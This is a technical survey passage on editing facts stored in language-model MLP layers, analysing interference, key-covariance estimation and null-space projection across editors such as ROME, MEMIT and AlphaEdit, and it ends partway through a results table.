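Whether a shifted value changes an answer depends on the fact's margin, which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, define as the gap between the score of the right answer and that of a competitor. Each score is the dot product of the MLP's output with the answer's vector $u$. If the model reads its answers directly from the edited layer, an edit changes the margin of the fact at $k_j$ against a competitor $a$ by

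$$p(k_e, k_j)\,(u_{\text{right}} - u_a)^T \delta$$

The right answer loses to $a$ only if this change is negative and larger than the margin.

Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris by shifting the margin between the two cities' scores by twice its original size. For another subject in Seattle with an overlap of 0.0125, the margin shrinks by 2.5% of the Space Needle's original margin, so the model still answers "Seattle" unless the two cities were almost tied. With an overlap of 0.59, as in the three-key example, it shrinks by 118% of the Space Needle's original margin, which would change the answer to "Paris" for a subject that started with the same margin. The small effect at the lower overlap is consistent with the small drop in GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score after a single ROME edit.

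Requiring every score to stay the same is much stricter than requiring every answer to stay the same. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) examined the stricter requirement in a simpler kind of model, which represents the entities in a database of facts as vectors. In 15 of the 16 relations studied, each with at least 1,000 protected facts, those facts constrained every dimension, so any nonzero update would change at least one of their scores.

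A fact whose margin is barely above zero can still be lost, because attention delivers slightly different keys in different contexts. Garcia and colleagues tested this by inserting MLPs of different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts, into a small transformer. On its own, an MLP recalled every fact once its smallest margin was positive, but the whole transformer did so reliably only when the margins were clearly above zero. An edited model could therefore recall a fact on one prompt but not on another.

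### Memories close to their limit

How much slack facts have depends on how full the memory is. Two groups worked out the limit in 2026 for a $d \times d$ matrix that stores $F$ facts with random Gaussian keys and answer vectors. The memory succeeds if every key gives its own answer the highest of the $F$ scores. For large $d$, the critical load is

$$\frac{F \log F}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

with the natural logarithm. Below this load, some matrix almost certainly stores all the facts, and above it almost certainly none does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the threshold for a variant in which each fact competes against its own separate set of wrong answers. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved it for the original problem, where all facts share the same answers.

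Barnfield and colleagues explain the logarithm with a short calculation. If the right answer's score is about 1, the other stored facts add noise of about $\sqrt{F}/d$ to each wrong answer's score. The largest of $F$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\log F}$ times that size, and it equals the right answer's score when $d^2 = 2F\log F$.

For $d = 1{,}000$, the threshold is about 46,500 facts, but the same matrix can return exact, freely chosen values for at most 1,000 keys. So a memory can answer correctly on far more facts than it has dimensions, but an exact edit to any one of them must then disturb others.

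Near the threshold, the memory can tolerate little of this disturbance. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix raises each right answer only just above its strongest competitor. The set of matrices that store all the facts also narrows, until any two of them point in almost the same direction. In a memory this full, nearly every fact would have a margin close to zero, so an edit would probably break other facts even if each value moved only slightly.

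If a memory has spare capacity, rank-one changes can correct some facts without changing the answers to others. In their proof, Barnfield and colleagues construct such a memory in two steps. They first store all the facts in most of the dimensions by adding one rank-one matrix per fact, which leaves a small share of facts with wrong answers or low margins. They then correct each of these with another rank-one matrix, written in a small block of dimensions reserved for the purpose. The corrections disturb the other facts by less than their margins, so those answers don't change. An editor for a language model has no such reserved block.

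It is unclear how close real models are to their limit. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the number of facts a trained language model stores grows with its parameters at the best possible rate. But a model could match that rate and still store only a fraction of the facts it has room for. The threshold also assumes a square matrix and random keys, and an MLP in GPT-2 XL has neither.

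Repeated edits can use up margins even in a memory with spare capacity. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a limit on the number of edits that can stay both local and general, and this limit grows only as $\sqrt{d}$. Disturbances of relative size $1/\sqrt{d}$ would add up to the size of a full residual after about $\sqrt{d}$ edits if they all pushed a value in the same direction, or after about $d$ edits if their directions were unrelated. The limit applies to the expected total disturbance, so a particular series of edits may cause more or less.

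### Ways around the floor

The floor assumes that the edit achieves its target exactly, that it changes one matrix while the keys stay fixed, and that every key in $C$ counts equally. Relaxing any of these assumptions can reduce the interference, but usually has some other drawback.

A softer edit, such as MEMIT's, stops short of the target value. If it achieves 90% of the residual, the squared disturbance falls to 81% of that of an exact edit. This can be worthwhile because the new answer only has to score higher than the alternatives, which may not require reaching the target. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) changes how the editor builds its target values so that the residuals of different edits interfere less. This makes the disturbances from many edits less likely to add up in the same direction, but it does not lower the minimum disturbance from a single edit of a given size.

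Spreading an edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, may also help. If each of $L$ layers supplies $1/L$ of the residual and the overlaps in different layers are unrelated, the total squared disturbance is about $1/L$ of what a single-layer edit would cause. If the same subjects overlap equally in every layer, spreading the edit doesn't reduce the disturbance. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME lost both its earlier edits and the unrelated facts within 25 successive edits to GPT-2 XL, and it collapsed in GPT-J too. MEMIT kept perfect scores in GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. The two editors also differ in ways other than the number of layers, so the comparison doesn't show that spreading the edit made the difference.

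More dimensions reduce the typical change, but they may not separate keys that are similar for a reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, studied a memory that passes its keys through $R$ random features and adds up one rank-one matrix per item. The interference with item $i$ among $N$ items is approximately

$$\frac{N-1}{R} + \sum_{j \ne i} K_{ij}^2$$

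where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two items. Extra features shrink only the first term. If an item has a single neighbour with a similarity of 0.6, the cosine between the retrieved value and the correct one can't exceed about 0.86, however large $R$ is. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the predicted curves on synthetic data and on image representations. Their memory doesn't apply a least-squares correction as ROME does, so the exact ceiling does not carry over. The split does match the distinction between crowding and shared features.

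An editor could also give some keys more weight in $C$, which would protect the corresponding facts at the expense of others. The same bound would then apply to the weighted sum. The weights could reflect how fragile each answer is, which the plain sum ignores. The sum also treats all output directions alike. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a change of a given size is far larger relative to normal variation in directions where a model's activations hardly vary. They don't assume that these directions carry important information, so a large relative change there is not necessarily harmful.

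Storing new facts outside the original weights avoids the interference floor altogether. Ren and colleagues found that simply looking up the new facts as text outperformed every weight editor they tested. Such a system has to determine whether a stored fact applies to each question, so its errors come from misjudging this rather than from interference. It also grows with the number of edits. *HoReN* (2026), which keeps its edits in a separate memory, adds about 4.08 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B for every 1,000 edits, or roughly 4,080 per edit, which is about the size of one residual-stream vector in that model.

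### Replacing the whole MLP

A more drastic option is to replace the MLP with one that stores the corrected list of facts. Dugan and colleagues tried this in one-layer transformers. When the new MLP stored an entirely different set of facts, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on other tokens rose by about 3%. When 10% of the facts changed, replacing the MLP scored about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

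Garcia and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16,384 facts about which author wrote which book. They trained an MLP with 512 hidden units on the facts, froze it, and trained a transformer around it to complete sentences such as "The author of 1984 is". They then reassigned up to 1,638 books to different authors. For the swap, they trained a new MLP on the full revised list and inserted it without adjusting the rest of the transformer. The other editors changed only the MLP's second matrix, with settings tuned separately for each editor and number of edits. The table shows the results with 10% of the facts changed. The score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

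| Method | New answers correct | Correct on paraphrases | Other facts intact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

ROME wrote most of the new facts but destroyed the old ones, while MEMIT preserved the old facts by writing almost nothing. AlphaEdit scored 0.924 with 2% of the facts changed. In a second comparison, Garcia and colleagues used an MLP with 1,024 hidden units whose weights they computed directly instead of training. Swapping scored above 0.98 with up to 10% of the facts changed, while the best tuned local editor scored 0.847 at 10%. The wider MLP may have left the local editors more room, but its weights were also produced differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

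Part of the gap comes from the limited number of dimensions. With 512 hidden units, the second matrix can map at most 512 keys to freely chosen values, so no change to it could have matched 1,638 arbitrary targets exactly.

The capacity threshold suggests a further reason. A square matrix with about as many entries as this second matrix could store roughly 7,400 random facts, or about 11,000 with the small-size correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture. The MLP stored 16,384, presumably because training had shaped its first matrix to produce keys that suited the answers. A local editor changes some answers without changing the keys to suit them, as a new MLP would. If this is right, much of the interference in these experiments came from keeping the first matrix unchanged, since an MLP of the same size could hold the revised facts almost perfectly.

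The method is far from working on a real language model. The transformer had one layer and no residual connection around its MLP, each title and author was a single token, and all the facts concerned one relation. Most importantly, building the new MLP requires a complete list of what the old one stores, and no one has such a list for a language model.

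## Errors in the estimated key covariance

Editors can only estimate the key covariance $C$ from a sample of text. A poor estimate raises interference above the minimum that any exact edit must cause, and a better estimate can remove the excess.

### What a wrong covariance costs

Suppose the model's keys have covariance $C$ but the editor uses $C'$. The edit still returns the target value for $k_e$. Any other key $k_i$ receives the share $k_e^T C'^{-1} k_i / (k_e^T C'^{-1} k_e)$ of the residual, and the squared changes add up to

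$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\Delta k_i\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2\, \frac{k_e^T C'^{-1} C\, C'^{-1} k_e}{(k_e^T C'^{-1} k_e)^2}$$

This equals the floor if $C'^{-1}k_e$ points in the same direction as $C^{-1}k_e$, and exceeds it otherwise. An estimate that is double the true covariance ($C' = 2C$) therefore does no harm in ROME, but in MEMIT it has the same effect as doubling the weight $\lambda$ on old knowledge.

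In the three-key example, if an editor sampled the first two keys and missed the third, its estimate of $C$ would be the identity matrix. Editing the first fact would then cause a total change of 1.64 times the squared residual, when the minimum possible is 1.47. The editor could not detect this from its own sample, which would give a total of exactly 1, all of it the intended change to the first fact. Editing the third fact causes a total change of 2.00 with either matrix, because $C$ happens to scale that key without changing its direction.

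The excess depends on how much the error in the estimate varies between directions. For each direction, $C'$ understates how much the keys use it by some factor. Let $\kappa$ be the largest of these factors divided by the smallest. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, then limits the total to $(\kappa+1)^2/(4\kappa)$ times the floor. In the three-key example, $\kappa$ is 2, so the excess can be at most 12.5%, and the edit to the first fact has an excess of 11.5%. Moderate errors like this add little to the total, but $\kappa$ can be much larger if $C'$ almost misses a direction that the model uses. With $\kappa = 100$, the total can reach about 25 times the floor.

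### How many keys an estimate needs

Radar engineers solve the same minimisation problem. An adaptive antenna array weights the signals from its sensors so that a signal from one chosen direction passes at full strength and as little as possible gets through from elsewhere. The best weights are $C^{-1}k/(k^TC^{-1}k)$, where $k$ describes the chosen direction and $C$ is the covariance of the interfering signals. The row vector of a ROME edit has the same formula.

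If the engineers estimate $C$ from $n$ independent Gaussian samples, the floor divided by the actual total is on average

$$\frac{n + 2 - d_k}{n + 1}$$

*Closed-Form Subspace Loss and Snapshot-Limited Dimension Selection for Beamspace MVDR Radar* (2026) gives this formula for the loss in signal quality. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (2026) calls it the Reed–Mallett–Brennan law and identifies it as the source of the rule of thumb that the loss is a factor of two with two samples per sensor.

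The formula predicts that sampling $2d_k$ keys roughly doubles the total disturbance and that sampling $10d_k$ keys increases it by about 11%. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's sample of 100,000 keys would increase it by about 7%. Keys are not Gaussian, and tokens from the same passage have related keys, so a real sample may need to be larger than the formula implies.

Gupta and colleagues tested small samples in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* to save time, because collecting MEMIT's 44 million keys per layer takes about 36 hours for GPT-J on one GPU. The table shows their results for single edits to GPT-J next to the prediction from radar. They made the edits with EMMET, a version of ROME that can also write batches of facts. Both scores are percentages of cases in which the model prefers the correct answer to an incorrect one.

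| Keys sampled per layer | Predicted floor ÷ actual total | New fact | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_k$ (16,384) | 0.0001 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| $2d_k$ | 0.50 | 100.0 | 71.8 |
| $3d_k$ | 0.67 | 100.0 | 75.2 |
| $4d_k$ | 0.75 | 100.0 | 74.7 |
| $10d_k$ | 0.90 | 100.0 | 76.6 |
| 44 million | 1.00 | 99.9 | 77.6 |

With $d_k$ keys, both scores are close to chance, presumably because the edits wrecked the model. From $2d_k$ upwards the edits always succeed, so the remaining error shows up only in the neighbouring facts. The pattern is the same in larger batches. After 1,024 edits at once, the neighbourhood score was 68.0 with $2d_k$ keys, 73.2 with $10d_k$ and 74.3 with the full sample.

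Gupta and colleagues recommend $10d_k$ keys, less than 0.4% of the usual number. Llama-2 7B needed more keys than the other models, and its matrix could not be inverted for small MEMIT batches with the smallest samples, which suggests that many of its keys are nearly redundant. When MEMIT wrote 16 facts at a time to Llama-2 7B, the neighbourhood score was 75.4 with $10d_k$ keys but 65.1 with all 44 million. This doesn't fit the theory, because a smaller sample can only add sampling error. The score must therefore also depend on something other than the total disturbance to Wikipedia keys.

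These experiments did not cover sequential editing or general abilities such as arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the small sample is enough for either. Many researchers have not adopted the smaller sample. For example, *AnyEdit++* (2026), an editor for long passages, still uses 100,000 Wikipedia samples and a weight of 15,000 on old knowledge, which it describes as the standard MEMIT setting.

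### Which text the keys come from

More Wikipedia text brings the estimate closer to the key covariance for Wikipedia text, but people also use language models for arithmetic, programming and conversation, and the keys for these tasks may lie in other directions. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by changing only the text used to estimate $C$.

Kwon and colleagues made their clearest comparison on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, because its pretraining data is public. They used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact edits into the model at once, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They compared four estimates of $C$. The first, the conventional estimate, came from 100,000 Wikipedia articles, about 55 million tokens. The second, a control, used another copy of Wikipedia, from the Dolma dataset.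 The third combined web text, code, scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia in the proportions of the pretraining data, and the fourth used text the model had generated. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Source of the keys | New answers | Neighbouring facts | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia | 83.0 | 48.1 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia from Dolma | 79.1 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
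| Pretraining mixture | 78.9 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| The model's own text | 76.7 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

The mathematics scores support the idea that Wikipedia is the wrong sample. Changing the copy of Wikipedia raised the GSM8K score by less than 3 points, and using the pretraining mixture added almost 11 more. Sample size can't explain this gain, because the mixture used only 100,000 tokens from each source, about nine times $d_k$ in this model. Its sampling error should therefore have been larger than that of the conventional estimate.

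The programming scores are less convincing. Most of the improvement on HumanEval already appears with the Dolma copy of Wikipedia, and the mixture's further gain of 0.6 points amounts to one more problem solved. Kwon and colleagues take the damage that remains with the Dolma copy as confirmation that encyclopedic text causes the harm, but the mixture left almost as much damage on HumanEval. Something other than its lack of code seems to have made the conventional Wikipedia sample worse than the control.

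The mixture contains only about 2% code and 0.6% mathematics. Even these small amounts could matter, because $C^{-1}$ is largest in the directions with the least estimated use. If Wikipedia text almost never uses a direction, adding a little mathematics can raise that direction's estimated use many times over and so keep the edit out of that direction.

### Sampling keys from the model itself

Developers rarely publish their training data, and training on instructions and human preferences changes a model after pretraining. Kwon and colleagues therefore estimate $C$ from the model's own output, a method they call Moir. They give the model one random token from its vocabulary, let it continue for up to 256 tokens, and repeat this 100,000 times. They then run the unfiltered text back through the model and collect the keys. The procedure takes about two hours per model, and any editing method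 that uses $C$ can use the estimate.

The random first token is there to make the text more varied. When OLMo-2 started from its beginning-of-text marker alone, over 52% of its texts opened with a marker from its chat format, and a published sample was mostly worked mathematics problems, explanations and refusals. With a random first token, no single opening appeared in more than 0.66% of the texts, which now included code in several languages, prose and quiz questions.

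Kwon and colleagues expected one random token to work best, because the model quickly returns to ordinary text after one odd token but not after a nonsensical string. On a combined score for general abilities, averaged over 1,000 to 5,000 edits, one random token scored 0.607, two to four scored 0.565 to 0.578, and the marker alone scored 0.544. But at 1,000 edits, one random token had the lowest score, and much of its lead comes from 5,000 edits, when every version had lost most of its abilities.

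Their evidence that self-generated text resembles the later training data is also indirect. They compared how predictable the model found each kind of text, and by this measure Wikipedia was three to four times further from the later training data than the model's own text was. They also prove that two sources have similar key covariances if their distributions over whole texts are similar. But two sources can be equally predictable and still contain very different texts, so similar predictability doesn't guarantee similar covariances.

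Qwen3-8B scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After AlphaEdit wrote 20,000 facts at once, it scored 79.9% with keys from the model's own text and 10.9% with Wikipedia keys. But with Wikipedia keys, the model got only 38.8% of the new answers' tokens right, so the update itself was not successful. At 10,000 facts, it got 62.0% of these tokens right with Wikipedia keys and 47.4% with self-generated ones.

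The effect also varies greatly between models. In the same test with 20,000 facts, GSM8K scores differed between the two key sources by about one point in OLMo-2 and by less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit mostly preserved both models' mathematical ability with either source, but it also wrote few of the new facts.

The MEMIT results for Llama-3.1 suggest that self-generated keys do not protect the model simply by weakening the edits, although they often make edits less successful. After 2,000 edits, edit success was slightly higher with self-generated keys than with Wikipedia keys (93.0% against 91.6%), and the GSM8K score was much higher (37.5% against 4.0%). But 37.5% is about half of the original 77.8%, and by 5,000 edits the score was close to zero with either source.

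After 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B, self-generated keys raised the GSM8K score from 0.2% to 56.5% but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 57.3% to 36.9%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell by 10 to 15 points in the other two models. Kwon and colleagues write that their method extends protection to new abilities instead of redistributing it, but these scores suggest that it does some of both, as one would expect from least squares. CounterFact's neighbouring facts are typical of an encyclopedia, so a sample with less encyclopedic text protects them less.

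A model therefore has no single correct $C$. The damage formula weights each key by how often it occurs in the text used to estimate $C$, so choosing that text means choosing which uses of the model to protect, and how much. A covariance computed before the first edit also leaves out the facts that edits have since written, unless the editor adds their keys.

### Why the editor sees nothing but the covariance

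Some changes to a layer's output matter more than others, and an editor might hope to use this. Kwon and colleagues prove that an exact edit can't, at least in the usual formulation. They add a matrix $G$ that gives more weight to some output directions, and minimise

$$\operatorname{tr}(G\,\Delta\, C\, \Delta^T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta K_E = R$$

where $K_E$ holds the keys of the new facts and $R$ their residuals. Whatever $G$ is, one solution is

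$$\Delta = R\,(K_E^T C^{-1} K_E)^{-1} K_E^T C^{-1}$$

The proof compares this update with any other exact edit. The two must agree on the new keys, so the other edit has the form $\Delta + M$ with $MK_E = 0$. Its objective is the sum of the objective for $\Delta$, the objective for $M$ and a cross term $2\operatorname{tr}(G\Delta CM^T)$. Since $\Delta C = R(K_E^TC^{-1}K_E)^{-1}K_E^T$, the cross term contains the factor $K_E^TM^T = (MK_E)^T = 0$, so it is zero. The objective for $M$ can't be negative, so no other exact edit has a lower objective than $\Delta$.

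The protected text therefore influences the edit only through $C$. Two samples with the same covariance produce the same update, even if one contains many answers that a small change would flip and the other contains none. For a single new fact, the update is the same as ROME's, and multiplying $C$ by a constant does not change it.

The proof assumes that the edit hits its targets exactly. MEMIT doesn't use $G$ either, but only because its objective leaves it out. Adding $G$ to MEMIT's penalty on old knowledge would make the solution depend on it. The proof also assumes that the same output directions matter for every key. If they differ from key to key, an editor could do better by giving more weight to the keys whose outputs matter most in the direction of the residual, which amounts to using a different $C$.

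In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) avoid the result by not fixing the target value in advance. Their editor changes the weights by gradient descent and removes the part of each step that would noticeably change the model's loss on a reference dataset. They prove that this test allows every change to a layer that preserves its outputs on the reference data, along with many changes that alter those outputs. Protecting keys is therefore stricter than necessary, and the looser condition leaves more room for the edit. They report an average loss of general ability below 1%. Their method still relies on the reference data to represent what the model should keep, so a poor sample could cause errors here too.

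### Two versions of one key

The bug in ROME's released code, which mixed two versions of the subject's key, was easy to mistake for a limit of the method. As Gupta and colleagues showed in *Rebuilding ROME*, the code computed

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_e - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

where $k_e$ is the averaged key and $k_o$, which should also have been $k_e$, is the key of the bare prompt.

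*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* found the same error independently. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for facts that made the model collapse and 9.60 for ordinary facts, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. If $k_e^TC^{-1}k_e$ had its usual size, a denominator 240 times too small would give the subject 240 times the residual whenever other text came before it. A key with an overlap of 0.0125 would receive three times the residual, enough to disrupt almost everything that passes through the layer.

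The corrected code almost entirely prevented the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Over the facts that had made GPT-2 XL collapse, the worst perplexity after a single edit was 26,085 with the original code and 71 with the corrected version, compared with 69 for the unedited model.

Nearly all the facts whose edits made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no text before it, and in these models its key is quite different from the key of the same word elsewhere. Moving the subject away from the start made its key look normal. Most newer models put a special token before every text, so the subject never comes first. When this token was removed from Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, editing such facts made those models collapse too. Llama-2 7B also collapsed on 21 of CounterFact's 21,919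 facts for a different reason, which remains unknown. The subjects of those 21 facts all end in a full stop.

The error also affected milder cases. Across 5,000 single edits to GPT-J, the original code produced a neighbourhood score almost 5 points lower than the corrected version did. When Gupta and colleagues made the same edits in sequence, the correction raised the share of successful edits from 62.4% to 97.9%. Older studies that used the original code therefore overstate the damage ROME does. The gradual decline that remained after the correction must have other causes.

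### Does the covariance block rephrasings?

Even an accurate $C$ also limits how far the new fact carries over to other ways of asking about it. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that this makes edits fail. They studied an editor called MEMIT-Merge, which writes several facts about one subject as a single value. The edited models completed statements like those used for editing, but often failed when a user asked for the same fact as a question with instructions.

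To explain this, Liu and colleagues compared two lengths. The tolerance is how much random noise can be added to the target value before the model stops reliably giving the new answer. The deviation is the length of $\Delta(\tilde k - k_e)$, where $\tilde k$ is the subject's key in the rephrased prompt. It measures how much the edit's contribution changes with the phrasing. They expect the edit to fail when the deviation exceeds the tolerance.

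| Model | Tolerance, one fact | Tolerance, several facts | Deviation using $C$ | Deviation using the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.9 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The problem arises mainly because the tolerance shrinks to between a quarter and a sixth of its single-fact size when one value has to encode several facts. The covariance $C$ also contributes. Replacing $C$ with the identity brings the deviation below the tolerance in Qwen2.5, but not in Llama-3.1. For a single fact, the tolerance is so large that the deviation stays below it whichever matrix is used.

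The covariance amplifies some differences between phrasings and shrinks others. In the toy case from the first section, $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the edited key is $(1, 1)$. With the identity in place of $C$, the rephrased keys $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1)$ each receive 90% of the residual. With $C$, the key $(1, 0.8)$ receives only 80%, because it differs from the edited key along the axis that stored keys seldom use, while $(0.8, 1)$ receives 99.8%. The measured deviations suggest that real rephrasings differ along seldom-used directions often enough to matter.

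Liu and colleagues also try to prove that $C^{-1}$ amplifies such differences, but their proof assumes that $K_E^TC^{-1}(\tilde k - k_e)$ is approximately zero. By their own formula for the update, the deviation would then be approximately zero too, so there would be nothing to amplify. The proof therefore fails, and the case for the trap depends on the measurements.

RoSE replaces $C$ with the identity and computes the target value from several phrasings of each fact. In Qwen2.5, it raised the success rate on questions with instructions from 75.5% to 86.7%, and removing either change lowered that rate. Accuracy on unrelated facts changed little, from 64.3% before editing to 63.8% with MEMIT-Merge and 63.3% with RoSE.

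From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that the covariance is redundant, because keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal. Their tests are too small to support this for heavily edited models. They mostly wrote a few facts about one subject at a time, and their longest sequence had 40 edits. After those 40 edits, RoSE's overall score in Llama-3.1 had fallen from 67.3% to 59.2%. Keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in Qwen2.5 and 0.11 in Llama-3.1. If the identity matrix replaced $C$, 1,000 edits with an overlap of 0.04 would shift an unrelated value by about 1.3 times the length of a typical residual if the residuals pointed in unrelated directions, and by more if they pointed the same way. Liu and colleagues also didn't test mathematics or programming, where Kwon and colleagues found the largest effects of changing $C$.

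The trap explains why an edit may not carry over to other phrasings of the same question. It doesn't explain damage to other facts, since removing $C$ did not reduce that damage. The two problems are hard to separate because a least-squares editor treats a rephrasing and a different subject alike. In the three-key example, replacing $C$ with the identity raises the third key's share of the edit from 0.59 to 0.80. This helps if that key is a rephrasing of the first fact but does harm if it belongs to another subject. Gupta and colleagues' small samples had a similar effect in GPT-J. With $2d_k$ keys instead of 44 million, single edits carried over to paraphrases slightly more often (97.4% versus 95.0%), but the neighbourhood score fell by almost 6 points.

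Neither the estimated covariance nor the identity matrix prevents an edit from affecting very similar subjects. In Qwen2.5, the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. With either matrix, after an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the model also credited Musk or his company with the iPhone 11.

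## What null-space projection shows about key overlap

A better covariance estimate reduces an edit's effect on protected keys. AlphaEdit is meant to eliminate that effect by restricting each update to directions that the protected keys do not use. If overlap with protected keys causes the damage, edits without that overlap should cause none, so AlphaEdit could test this explanation. AlphaEdit outperformed earlier editors by a wide margin, but its default version removes so little of the overlap that its success is weak evidence about the cause.

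### How AlphaEdit restricts an update

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They split $C = K_0K_0^T$ into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the squared components of the keys along it. If the eigenvalue is zero, no protected key uses the direction. With these unused directions as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projector is

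$$P = \hat U \hat U^T$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps its part in the unused directions and deletes the rest, so $PK_0 = 0$. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves every protected output unchanged, because $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$. This makes MEMIT's penalty on old knowledge redundant, and Fang and colleagues drop it. AlphaEdit solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W + \Delta P)K_E - V_E\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \gamma\|\Delta P\|^2$$

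where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and $\gamma$ is the weight of a penalty on the size of the update. For a single fact with no earlier edits, the update is

$$\Delta P = \frac{\delta\,(Pk_e)^T}{\gamma + k_e^T P k_e}$$

This is the ROME update with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$ and a slightly larger denominator. ROME weights each direction by the inverse of its eigenvalue, while AlphaEdit weights it by either 0 or 1.

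In the toy case from the first section, where $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1 and $k_e = (1, 1)$, the result depends heavily on the eigenvalue cutoff the editor uses to define the null space. The table gives the total change in units of the squared residual, neglecting $\gamma$.

| Weighting | Share along the first axis | Share along the second axis | Total squared change at stored keys |
|---|---|---|---|
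| $C^{-1}$, as in ROME | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $P$ without the first axis | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $P$ with both axes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.25 |
| $P$ with neither axis | – | – | no edit possible |

After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Llama-3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On neighbouring facts, which should not have changed, it scored 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% before editing. Even AlphaEdit therefore lowered the score on these facts by 21.6 points.

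Comparing AlphaEdit with MEMIT doesn't isolate the effect of AlphaEdit's projector, because AlphaEdit also drops the penalty on old knowledge and adds a penalty on update size. When Fang and colleagues added their projection code to three other editors, editing scores improved by an average of 28% and general abilities by 43%. But in their formulas, the projected version of MEMIT also replaces $K_0K_0^T$ with the identity matrix, so the gain could come from that change instead.

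Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. By 5,000 edits, success had fallen to 48–49% in all four models they tested, about the rate expected from guessing between the old and new answers. They suggest that the edits had used up the null space. But GPT-J's score rose again to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation because later edits cannot free directions that earlier ones have used. *BetaEdit*, using a stricter test, reports 95.9% success for AlphaEdit in GPT-J after 5,000 edits, so the collapse in at least that model may be an artefact.

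### Why the protected keys still change

An editor cannot satisfy $PK_0 = 0$ exactly and still change the model. Gupta and colleagues point out that $C$ becomes invertible once it contains $d_k$ independent keys. In Llama-3 8B, $d_k$ is 14,336, and 100,000 varied keys normally include that many independent ones. $C$ then has no zero eigenvalues, so its null space contains only the zero vector and the true projector is $P = 0$, which reduces every edit to zero.

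AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.01, and *BetaEdit* uses 0.02. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) give the same reason for the cut-off. Exact protection is possible only for a set of keys too small to span the space, such as those of a few thousand earlier edits.

With a cut-off $\tau$, every direction that $P$ keeps has an eigenvalue below $\tau$, so

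$$\|\Delta P K_0\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta P\,C\,P\Delta^T) \le \tau\,\|\Delta P\|_F^2$$

The left side is the total squared change at the protected keys, or the average if the editor divides $C$ by the number of keys. The projector limits this change only in proportion to the size of the update, so the change can grow without limit if the updates do, however small $\tau$ is.

*BetaEdit* calls the norm of this change knowledge leakage and tracks it over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout and was often larger than MEMIT's. Least squares would predict this, even though AlphaEdit was designed to have no leakage. ROME's weights give the smallest total change that an exact edit can cause, so replacing them with zeros and ones can only raise the total for an edit that delivers the same value, as in the toy case.

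*BetaEdit* also compares the editors over longer sequences. Each edit wrote one fact, and every editor kept a record of earlier edits. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the new answer was the model's top prediction after 5,000 CounterFact edits.

| Editor | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
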